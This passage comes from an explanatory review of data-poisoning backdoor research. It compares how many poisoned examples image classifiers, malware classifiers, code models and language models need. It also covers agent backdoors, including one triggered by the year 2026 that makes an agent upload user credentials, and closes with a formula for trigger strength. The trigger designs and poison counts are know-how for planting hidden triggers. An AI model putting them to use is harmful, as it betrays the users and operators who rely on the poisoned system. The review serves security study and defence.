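Turner and colleagues then altered the target-class pictures before adding the trigger, while keeping them recognisable to a person. One method used adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes calculated to make a separately trained network misclassify a picture. They limited the total length of the change to 300, an average of about 5 on the 0–255 scale for each colour value. With 75 of these poisoned examples, the attack passed 50% success for half of the target classes. With unaltered pictures, it had passed 50% for one class at 17 times that number of examples.

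The second method used a generative network to move each picture part of the way towards another class. It also led to higher attack success than ordinary pictures did, and with both methods, larger changes gave higher success.

Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on 300 poisoned car pictures during training to check whether the network was relying on the trigger. With the trigger, the loss was similar to that on clean pictures, and often much lower. Without it, the loss stayed high throughout, so the network had never learned to classify these pictures by their content.

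Poisoning the entire target class made the network misclassify every ordinary picture of that class, because it had learned to identify the class by the trigger alone. This is one of the few cases in which poisoning ruined clean accuracy on a class, and the poisoned examples had their true labels.

The trigger's visibility still mattered. For the "dog" class, Turner and colleagues lowered the shift in each trigger pixel from 255 to 64, 32 or 16. These fainter triggers failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300 or more. With 300, success rose as the shift increased from 16 to 64, then stayed about the same up to 255. Lin and colleagues' later grids also showed that more poisoned images could make up for a weaker trigger, and that extra strength stopped helping beyond a certain point.

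Data augmentation with random flips and 2-pixel crops made the single-corner trigger essentially ineffective, presumably because it often moved or cut the pattern. When Turner and colleagues put the pattern in all four corners, augmentation made the trigger more effective. They suggest that altered copies make the ordinary task harder, so the network relies more on the trigger. Without augmentation, the four-corner trigger did about as well as the single-corner one, although it changes four times as many pixels.

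### True labels with a trigger that never appears in training

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) found a case in which giving poisoned examples their true labels barely weakened the backdoor. They retrained the last layer of a pretrained AlexNet to distinguish a source class from a target class in ImageNet, and repeated this for ten random pairs.

Each poisoned picture was a target-class picture with its true label, altered by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale at any pixel. The alterations made AlexNet's internal features for the picture resemble those for a source-class picture with a coloured patch on it. This patch, the trigger, was 30 pixels wide on a 224-pixel-wide picture and was visible only at test time, at random positions.

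Saha and colleagues report accuracy on source pictures with the patch. There are only two classes, so every error assigns a picture to the target class, and the attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy. The attack success rate was 1.3% for a clean network and 56.3% after poisoning with 100 pictures.

They then compared this with ordinary dirty-label poisoning, which uses visible patches and false labels, at four different numbers of poisoned examples. The target class had 800 clean training pictures.

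| Poisoned pictures | Share of all pictures labelled as the target | Hidden trigger, true labels | Visible trigger, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9% | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 11.1% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 20.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 33.3% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

These poisoning rates are very high. At the largest count, a third of the "target" pictures were poisoned. Saha and colleagues describe 100 poisoned pictures as 12.5% because they divide by the 800 clean ones, but they divide by all 1,200 pictures to get 33% for 400.

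The two columns are within 5 percentage points of each other, while results for individual pairs of classes typically varied by about 15. The frozen layers explain why this differs from the result of Turner and colleagues, who found that true labels made poisoning much less effective. The last layer receives only the features, and the features of a poisoned picture resemble those of a source picture with a patch, so the label is false relative to that layer's input. The effect of a label depends on whether it fits the information available to the part of the network that is learning.

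Another experiment by Saha and colleagues, which matched the features at an earlier layer, supports this reading. The attack's success rate was 49.6% when they retrained only the last layer and 35.4% when they retrained all three fully connected layers. Retraining all three allowed the network to learn new features, in which the poisoned pictures don't have to resemble patched source pictures.

They also varied two other properties, keeping 100 poisoned pictures:

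| Property | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the change to each pixel value | 8: 54.0% | 16: 56.3% | 32: 57.8% |
| Width of the test patch in pixels | 15: 37.0% | 30: 56.3% | 60: 88.2% |

Quadrupling the pixel limit added less than 4 points, well within the variation between pairs. Patch width mattered far more, but Saha and colleagues note that a bigger patch can also hide the object. When the object is hidden, a two-class network may predict the target class without having learned the trigger. Testing a clean network with 60-pixel patches would show how much of the 88.2% is due to hiding the object.

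In a test with 20 classes and 400 poisoned pictures, the backdoor succeeded 69.3% of the time when it had to work on a single source class. When it had to work on every class, success fell to 30.7%, against 5% by chance. Saha and colleagues attribute the fall to greater variety, because the same number of poisoned pictures had to imitate patched pictures from many classes instead of one. The result appears to favour the narrower rule, while Truong and colleagues found the opposite with visible triggers. However, their test varied where the poisoned pictures came from.

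### Clean-label triggers in images, text and sound

Turner and colleagues tested unaltered clean-label poisoning only on CIFAR-10. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compared poisoned examples with true and false labels on several kinds of data, without making the examples harder to classify.

The image experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The triggers were squares of random pixels, each square 4, 8 or 12 pixels wide, added to between 25 and 850 of 50,000 training pictures. With false labels, the attack's success rate reached 100% on both datasets once 300 pictures were poisoned. With true labels, even the 12-pixel trigger did poorly on Fashion-MNIST, and poisoning 850 pictures instead of 300 barely helped. That trigger covers 18% of the picture, so low visibility can't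 explain the poor results.

Clean-label poisoning worked significantly better on CIFAR-10. Koffas and colleagues suggest a version of the salience account, in which a colour trigger carries more information because it has three channels instead of one. But CIFAR-10 is also harder to classify: their networks misclassified 10–15% of its clean test pictures, compared with about 6% for Fashion-MNIST, so more error probably remained for a trigger to remove. Because the datasets differ in both colour and difficulty, comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.

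The text experiments make a better comparison. The trigger was a phrase of one to four words, added to film reviews labelled positive or negative, or to news articles labelled by topic. Clean-label poisoning worked on the reviews without a very large poisoning rate, but it needed more poisoned examples on the news articles. Koffas and colleagues point out that most words in a news article are closely related to its topic, while only a few words in a review show whether the writer liked the film. The trigger is therefore less useful for predicting the label of a news article than that of a review.

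Salience predicts the opposite, if anything. The networks' inputs were limited to 250 words of each review and 197 of each article, so the same phrase made up slightly less of a review. The largest poison count was also a smaller share of the target class for reviews, about 2% compared with 4%. However, the reviews have only two classes, which can raise the baseline success rate to as much as 50%.

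Koffas and colleagues used a 7 kHz tone lasting 20–80 milliseconds as the trigger in recordings of spoken words, partly because it differs from the normal recordings. When the poisoned recordings had false labels, a convolutional network learned the trigger almost perfectly from 100 or more of them. When the labels were true, the spoken word already identified the label, and the tone failed on both of their networks and both versions of the dataset, except that long tones slightly raised the attack's success rate in one combination of network and dataset.

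The fourth kind of data was graphs, sets of linked points such as the atoms in a molecule. Every poisoned graph received a false label, so these experiments don't test clean-label poisoning. Adapting the trigger to each graph, instead of using a fixed trigger, raised the attack's success rate from 86.0% to 99.2% on one dataset and neural network.

### Changing only the trigger's values

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, studied classifiers that label Windows programs as harmless or malicious. The classifiers combine many decision trees rather than using a neural network, and their input is more than 2,300 features of each program. A trigger overwrites a fixed set of 17 or 19 of these features. Harmless programs with the trigger keep their "harmless" label in training, and the attack succeeds if the classifier then labels malware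 with the trigger as harmless. Malware that a clean classifier would also have missed doesn't count.

Utomo and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and changed only the values written into the trigger features, which they chose in eight ways. They also compared poisoning random harmless programs with poisoning harmless programs that resemble malware. The table shows the average success over three runs for four of the eight methods.

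| Values in the trigger | 2018 data, random | 2018 data, malware-like | 2024 data, random | 2024 data, malware-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 77.7% | 97.9% | 15.7% | 99.1% |
| Values at the 95th percentile | 45.6% | 93.7% | 9.7% | 92.7% |
| Harmless-looking values that occur together | 46.9% | 86.9% | 7.2% | 72.3% |
| Values from typical harmless programs | 5.8% | 42.7% | 2.7% | 67.2% |

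Within a column, rare values did much better than typical ones. That fits the salience account, but rare values also give the classifier a cleaner rule. Few other programs have them, so hardly any malware in the training data contradicts the rule that programs with these values are harmless. Typical values appear in many clean programs, where other features already explain the label.

Across each row, the trigger's values stay fixed and only the programs carrying them change. Choosing malware-like programs raised success for all eight methods on both datasets, by 14 to 87 points. Utomo and colleagues explain that these programs lie closer to the boundary between the two classes, which makes the trigger easier to associate with "harmless". Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in a different kind of model by altering pictures, whereas Utomo and colleagues left the programs' other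 features unchanged. The study manipulated lists of features rather than working programs, but that doesn't affect the comparison between rows and columns.

### Which results separate fit from salience

Three sets of experiments vary how well the poisoned examples fit their labels while keeping the trigger the same: the comparisons of true and false labels by Koffas and colleagues, the altered pictures of Turner and colleagues, and the choice of malware-like programs. Attack success changed greatly in each, so salience can't be the whole explanation. Using fainter patterns, larger patches or rarer feature values changes both how much the trigger stands out and how easily a model can build a rule from it. The hidden-trigger comparison changes the labels and the poisoned pictures together, so it is weaker evidence about either explanation.

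Salience could still be the explanation, because altering a picture weakens its content and may make the unchanged trigger stand out more by comparison. If so, washing out the content almost completely should produce the strongest backdoor.

Turner and colleagues added random noise to the "dog" pictures before applying the trigger. A little noise typically raised the backdoor's success rate, but heavy noise made the backdoor ineffective. They suggest that when a picture has almost no content left, the network can fit it with a weak link between trigger and label, which is then too weak to override a clear picture at test time. Adversarial perturbations instead add evidence for a wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to overcome that evidence.

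Heavy noise might also camouflage a small black and white pattern, in which case the salience account could still be right. Camouflage doesn't explain the results for the generative network's images, because they were blurry, which should have made a sharp corner pattern more conspicuous. These images still produced weaker backdoors than the adversarial perturbations did, especially when the changes were large.

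## Experiments that count the poisoned examples a model needs

Most of the experiments so far used a training set of fixed size, where doubling the poisoning rate also doubles the poison count, so they can't show whether an attack's success depends on the rate or the count. The distinction matters more as datasets grow. In 2017, Chen and colleagues reported that around 50 poisoned examples among about 600,000 photographs, a rate of 0.008%, were enough for an attack success rate above 90% in face recognition. A dataset a thousand times larger would need about 50,000 poisoned examples if success depends on the rate, but still only about 50 if it depends on the count.

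To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary the clean and poisoned data independently. The smallest version of the design has four training sets:

| | 10,000 clean examples | 100,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 poisoned | 9% | 1% |

If the poisoning rate determines whether the attack works, the two sets at 1% should give the same attack success rate, even though one has ten times as many poisoned examples. If the number of poisoned examples determines it, success should be the same across each row. More clean data usually also means more training steps, which complicates the comparison.

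### Pretraining on 6 to 260 billion tokens

The largest test of this kind is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

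They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text the models wrote for 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50 per token.

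| Poisoned documents | Result, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 100 | no successful attack |
| 250 | perplexity rose by more than 200 |
| 500 | perplexity rose by more than 200 |

The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of its 260 billion training tokens. The same number of documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, for which 100 documents were too few. If the required number grew in proportion to the training data, the larger model would have needed more than 2,100.

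The "near-constant" threshold could still differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models, because only three counts were tested and each model's threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. A requirement that grew with the cube root of the data would be slightly too steep to fit, since it would rise by a factor of 2.8 (the cube root of 21.7, the ratio of 260 billion to 12 billion). The training curves give finer evidence. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared at a similar stage in every model, and the ranges over the three seeds overlapped throughout training. The curves for 250 documents agreed less closely.

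Model size and clean data mostly grew together in these runs. A larger model may learn from fewer examples, which could offset any tendency of the extra clean data to weaken the backdoor. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects by varying the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size, but they cover only the two smaller models.

### Changing the mixture and the order

Souly and colleagues tested other properties of the data with less compute by resuming training from saved copies of Pythia, an open model from 2023 with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger here was three invented Latin-sounding words, after which the model was meant to switch from English to German.

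In one experiment, models trained for 300 steps at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Each step used a batch of 1,024 text samples, so a full run included between about 300 and 15,000 poisoned samples. After the same number of poisoned samples, attack success was similar across poisoning rates, even though the models trained at low rates had by then processed far more clean text.

The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples when they were packed more densely into each batch. At a density of 50%, two batches supply 1,024 poisoned samples, while at 10% it takes ten batches to supply as many. The model updates its weights once per batch, so the sparser mixture gives it five times as many updates from the same number of poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive updates, and that the poison count predicts success well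 when poisoned samples are too rare to share a batch. They didn't test this directly.

Pythia learned the backdoor regardless of how much clean training came first. The experiment used copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, each then trained at the same learning rate (the size of each update) on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. All three had high attack success rates after four such batches. Four batches hold 4,096 poisoned samples, many more than the 250 documents that were enough in the main experiment. The two experiments differ in model and behaviour, but the gap is in the direction the explanation about updates predicts.

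Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor over at least 1,700 steps. The rate depended on how the poisoned samples had been mixed in, even among mixtures that had all produced nearly 100% success. The number of poisoned examples a model needs, measured at the end of poisoning, therefore doesn't predict how long the backdoor will last.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100 times more clean data

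Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they carried the trigger. They varied the total number of fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and repeated each setting five times. The attack success rate again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples.

To summarise the results, they searched for simple equations that fit them. For Llama, with β poisoned examples among n in total, the result was:

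attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Solving the equation for a 50% success rate gives about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the requirement by only about a fifth. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit equally well, and the printed coefficients are too rough for exact counts. Their equation for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gives 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples among 1,000. But in the experiment, which used the German-switching task, success passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000.

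In the Llama experiment, only the number of harmless requests varied independently. For every poisoned example, the training set also contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The examples that teach the model when not to comply therefore always matched the poisoned ones in number, and the share of harmful requests that were poisoned stayed at 50%. The experiment shows that adding unrelated clean data barely dilutes a backdoor, but it doesn't show that this holds for all clean data.

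The order of the examples mattered more than the amount of clean data. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they were concentrated at the end, 100 or more were still very effective, but 20 were not. Those concentrated at the start were mostly ineffective by the end, because enough clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Yet 20 examples could leave a backdoor when they came first but not when they came last. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they found that poisoning at the end required fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. Clean data that come first can evidently make a backdoor harder to learn in fine-tuning, though they didn't in Pythia.

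The learning rate mattered even more. With the trigger, the behaviour and the total number of examples (1,000) fixed, cutting GPT-3.5's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### Code models trained on fewer than ten poisoned examples

Even if the number of poisoned examples a model needs barely changes with dataset size, a smaller number may not be enough. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested much lower counts in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*. They fine-tuned three models released between 2021 and 2023, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to describe what a piece of Java code does. The trigger was an added line of code that has no effect when the program runs, and the target output was one fixed, false description. An unpoisoned model would almost never write that exact sentence, so the attack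 success rate without a backdoor is close to zero.

The standard training set had 10,000 examples, and the poisoning rate ranged from 0.01% to 10%. At 0.01%, or one poisoned example, no backdoor worked. In all but one combination of model and trigger, the backdoor's success rate rose from zero to above 80% between three and nine poisoned examples (0.03% to 0.09%). The exception, PLBART with the most variable trigger, was still at 9.4% with ten poisoned examples. Above a poisoning rate of 0.5%, every combination exceeded 95% success. Each model went through the data ten times, so it processed nine poisoned examples a total of 90 times.

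Wang and colleagues then kept the number of poisoned examples at 20 and enlarged the dataset. PLBART did not learn the backdoor at any dataset size of 100,000 or more. The table gives the attack success rates for the other two models.

| Trigger | Model | 100,000 to 300,000 examples | 454,451 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same line every time | CodeT5 | above 70% | 2.2% |
| Same line every time | CodeT5+ | above 60% | 2.9% |
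| Line built from a few options | CodeT5 | mostly above 50%, but 10% at 250,000 | 14.1% |
| Line built from a few options | CodeT5+ | mostly above 50%, but 10% at 300,000 | 0.2% |
| Different line every time | CodeT5 | above 50% below 250,000, under 2% at 300,000 | 0% |
| Different line every time | CodeT5+ | above 50% below 250,000, 49.3% at 300,000 | 0.02% |

The paper describes 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 as enough to plant a backdoor, but the highest success rate at that size was 14.1%. The isolated drops to 10% suggest that results vary a lot between runs.

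These results contradict the idea that a backdoor needs a strictly fixed number of poisoned examples. With the unchanging trigger, nine or ten were enough among 10,000, but 20 were too few among 454,451, so the requirement at least doubled. The results contradict a fixed poisoning rate more strongly. At a rate of 0.01%, one poisoned example among 10,000 had no effect, while 20 among 200,000 produced a working backdoor with all three triggers on CodeT5 and CodeT5+. The requirement seems to rise with the dataset size but far less than proportionally, as in the Llama equation. When the number of poisoned examples is near the threshold, even a small rise in the requirement can make the attack fail.

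Four other properties changed success while the count stayed fixed:

- **Consistency.** Below a rate of 0.1%, the unchanging line worked best, followed by the line built from a few options and then the line that was different every time. The ease-of-fit account predicts this order, because a trigger that varies gives the model a less consistent rule to fit.
- **Length.** Wang and colleagues added one to ten tokens to the trigger line. With five poisoned examples, CodeT5+ averaged 2.4% success for one to five extra tokens and 29.6% for six to ten. Neighbouring lengths didn't differ significantly.
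- **Rarity.** Across 96 triggers that differed in one word, rarer words tended to work better, but the correlation was weak: −0.22 on CodeT5, −0.40 on PLBART, and −0.11 on CodeT5+, where nearly every trigger already worked. As with the rare feature values in malware triggers, both accounts can explain this.
- **Batch size.** With ten poisoned examples, average success fell from above 80% when the model updated its weights after every example to below 5% when it updated after every 32.

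A larger batch dilutes each poisoned example with clean ones, but over a fixed number of passes it also gives the model far fewer updates, so the batch result is hard to attribute to dilution alone. PLBART's clean descriptions normally score 18.3 for similarity to human-written ones, but they scored 2.7 with batches of 32, so that model had hardly learned its ordinary task either.

More passes through the same poisoned examples can weaken a backdoor. With five poisoned examples and the unchanging trigger, CodeT5+ exceeded 90% success after the fourth pass but fell to about 25% by the tenth. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the model memorising the five whole pieces of code instead of learning the line they share. Repeating the same five examples made this memorisation easier, and adding five new ones would have hindered it.

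### A 2026 sweep in which 750 examples were too few

The threshold was much higher with a newer model and a more elaborate behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, as an agent that completes tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The trigger was the year 2026 in the date given to the model. The target behaviour was to issue the correct command along with an extra one that uploaded the user's credentials.

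The 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. Each combination near the threshold was run with four seeds. A backdoor counted as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%.

No run reached 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the share does not, and they add that grouping the runs by share shows no steady trend:

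| Poisoned share of the data | Runs that reached 90% |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 (46%) |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

Success does rise with the poisoned share, from none of the runs to all of them, with one dip that could easily be chance in 17 runs. Some trend is unavoidable, because runs with more poisoned examples also tend to have a higher poisoned share. The failure of every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever its share, is better evidence that the count matters.

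Even that comparison is confounded by training length, because every run made two passes through its data. With batches of 32, a run with 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples took about 97 steps, while one with 750 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples took about 246. Runs with a higher share of poisoned examples therefore tended to have fewer steps, which may have hidden some benefit of a high share. Repeating the sweep with the same number of steps in every run would settle this.

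Near the threshold, the outcome also depended heavily on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four seeds gave attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%, though their final training losses differed by less than 0.007. The threshold is best read as a range in which success becomes likely. Pallakonda and colleagues decline to give a probability of success for any single combination of poisoned and clean counts, because four runs are too few.

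### What the clean examples do

The clean count clearly affected how the models responded to requests without the trigger, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. The next table covers the 63 runs that reached 90%, and its last two rows cover these requests.

| Clean examples | 795 | 1,193 | 1,591 | 1,988 | 2,386 | 3,181 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached 90% | 11 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 23 |
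| Runs that issued the extra command on at most 2% of untriggered requests | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Median share of untriggered requests with the extra command | 94% | 86% | 13% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

With 795 clean examples, most of the "installed" models had learned the behaviour without learning the trigger, since they issued the extra command almost regardless of the year.

The dividing line was near equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor installed produced the extra command on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. If learning a trigger means producing the command when it is present and not when it is absent, the number of clean examples matters, and the count rule describes only how the model learns the behaviour.

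This result supports the ease-of-fit account. With 2,000 poisoned and 795 clean examples, a model that always adds the command fits 72% of the training data without using the year. With more clean examples, always adding the command fits a smaller share of the data, so training favors distinguishing 2026 from other years. The year was equally conspicuous in every run, so salience can't explain the change.

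### Why the thresholds differ

Under a count rule, the number of poisoned examples a model needs barely changes as clean data grow. That number depends on the trigger, the behaviour and the training method, so two studies can both fit the rule even if one finds that about 200 examples are needed and the other about 1,000.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The backdoor's success rose detectably above the noise at 15 poisoned examples and was nearly complete at 50. The paper presents both thresholds as specific to its set-up.

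| Experiment | Measure of success | Poisoned examples needed | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code models, 10,000 examples | 80% | up to 9, with one exception | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 | close to 100% | 50 | 200 steps |
| GPT-3.5, switching to German | 80% | 50–90 | 1 |
| Pretraining, gibberish | perplexity rise above 50 | 101–250 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra command | 90% | 750 or more | 2 |

Several differences could explain why the last row is so much higher than the pretraining result. The pretraining trigger was a rare string with no competing variants. The Qwen3-4B trigger was a year in a field that every clean example filled with one of six earlier years, so the model had to distinguish nearly identical inputs. The pretrained model only had to produce gibberish, which can take almost any form, while the agent had to issue one exact command along with the correct one. Each gibberish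 document also contained hundreds of random tokens to learn from. The agent study also used LoRA and a stricter criterion.

Nobody has varied these one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. The learning-rate test on GPT-3.5 shows how far a single training setting can move the threshold. The number 250 therefore doesn't transfer to other behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises this objection, noting that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data and that models with 13 billion parameters are far smaller than the most advanced ones.

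A number of poisoned examples that teaches a model a simple trigger rule can fail to teach it a harder one. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two triggers of the same mathematical form, each defined by a secret key, using the same numbers of poisoned examples for both. With one kind of key, the rule depended on a single position in the input, and the models learned it. With the other, learning the rule was equivalent to a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve, and success stayed at chance.

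### Larger models and different triggers

Souly and colleagues didn't study agents, and they left open how well backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, all on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model to act as an agent, using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a particular command when the trigger appeared.

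One trigger was a string of ten unusual characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three seeds.

| Model size | File path | Unusual characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
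| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures aren't comparable with ordinary attack success rates. If every attempt at every prompt were equally likely to succeed, a chance of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7% over 32 attempts.

All three models were trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean data, so differences in data don't explain why attack success rose with model size. This is consistent with the possibility that, in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the larger models' size offset the dilution of the poison by their additional clean data. However, Hu and colleagues measured success after further clean training, so their final figures don't show whether larger models learned the backdoor better or retained it better. They suggest that larger models retain it better.

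The 4-billion-parameter model still responded to some extent at the lower poisoning rate of 0.0005%. That is about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in 250 of the gibberish documents. However, each lower-rate model was trained only once, and "some response" in 32 attempts is a much weaker standard than reliable gibberish.

If standing out means being rare, the salience account predicts that the string that never occurs in normal text should work better than the ordinary-looking path, but it worked far less often. Its placement doesn't seem to be the reason, since it worked 10.5% of the time in an attached block of text and 12.5% at a random position in the request. But the triggers also differ in meaning and variety. A file path is naturally connected with computer commands, and the path trigger was a family of related strings, while the other trigger was always the same string.

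Lin and colleagues tested combinations of poisoning rate and trigger strength, but only in small image classifiers. For language models, the closest equivalent is the trigger-length test by Wang and colleagues, which used five or ten poisoned examples among 10,000. None of these studies varies both the number of poisoned examples, over a range, and how much the trigger stands out, in graded steps, in a model with billions of parameters. So it isn't known whether a more conspicuous trigger would reduce the number of poisoned documents needed from 250 to 100, or whether that number depends mainly on the behaviour being taught.

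## Mathematical models of trigger strength and poisoning rate

Experiments show that more poisoned examples can make up for a weaker trigger, but they don't give the exact relationship between the two. If poisoned examples become a hundred times rarer, the trigger might have to be twice as strong or a hundred times as strong. A mathematical model can give an exact answer, but only for data simple enough to describe with a formula.

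*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates the exchange rate between trigger strength and poisoning rate for two classifiers. One is linear, so it adds up its inputs with fixed weights. The other also has a neuron that can learn to detect the trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same data to study what happens when only the training trigger gets stronger.

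### The shared model

Each example is a list of numbers x, such as the pixel values of a picture, with a label of +1 or −1. The positive examples scatter around a mean μ and the negative ones around −μ. Both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The attacker takes a fraction π of the positive class, adds the trigger αv to each example and changes its label to −1. Here v is a direction of length 1 and α is the trigger strength. The training data then form three clusters:

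| Cluster | Share of the training data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positive examples | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Ordinary negative examples | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned examples | π/2 | μ + αv | −1 |

In this model, π is the poisoned share of one class, so the poisoning rate over the whole training set is π/2. The test trigger matches the training trigger.

Distances only matter relative to how much the data ordinarily vary, so the formulas measure them in standard deviations:

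- **S** is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either class mean. The best clean accuracy is Φ(S), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93.3%.
- **T** is the length of the direction v in these units. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 along v, then T = 1/2.
- **A = αT** is the trigger's strength in standard deviations.

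The main results assume that the trigger is orthogonal to the difference between the classes, so it does not affect a clean classifier's predictions. The attack success rate then cannot fall below 1 − Φ(S), or 6.7% when S = 1.5, because a clean classifier already misclassifies that share of positive examples as negative.

### Why a linear classifier needs a much stronger trigger

The linear classifier gives each example x a score f(x) = w·x + c and predicts the label from the score's sign. Training sets w and c to minimise the average squared difference between scores and labels.

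Without poisoning, the weight along the trigger direction is zero. When π is small, poisoning changes it to approximately

(π/2) × A × (−1 − S²/(1 + S²))

The formula multiplies the poisoned examples' share of the data, their displacement and their remaining error. The error term comes from the clean classifier, which gives ordinary positive examples an average score of S²/(1 + S²), or 0.69 when S = 1.5. The poisoned examples are labeled −1, so their scores are too high by 1.69 on average.

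At test time, the trigger again displaces an example by A, so the score changes by the new weight times A, which is proportional to πA². If π is 100 times smaller, A² must be 100 times larger for the same effect, so the trigger must be 10 times stronger. In general, the required α is proportional to π^(−1/2).

The product of displacement and remaining error combines the two explanations of why models learn triggers. Displacement measures how far the trigger stands out from ordinary variation, and remaining error measures how much loss the trigger can still remove. If either is zero, the classifier learns nothing about the trigger.

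The product also applies to clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to negative examples and keeps their labels. The remaining error on these examples is only 1/(1 + S²), or 0.31 when S = 1.5, so the same trigger on the same number of examples gets 5.5 times less weight than it would with flipped labels. This is consistent with the label experiments, since true labels leave less error for the trigger to reduce.

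As the trigger gets stronger, its effect levels off. In the limit where π is very small and A is large, Seddik and Seddik find

attack success rate = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × e/(e + 2)), where e = πA²

The success rate rises from the floor towards a ceiling of Φ(S + 1/S), which is 98.5% when S = 1.5. The backdoor always fails on some triggered examples because their ordinary features are unusually positive.

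### How a trigger detector changes the exchange rate

The second classifier adds a squared term to the score:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The neuron measures how far an example lies along a direction u and squares the result. The number β sets how strongly the squared value affects the score. Without poisoning, β is zero because the squared term doesn't help separate the two classes.

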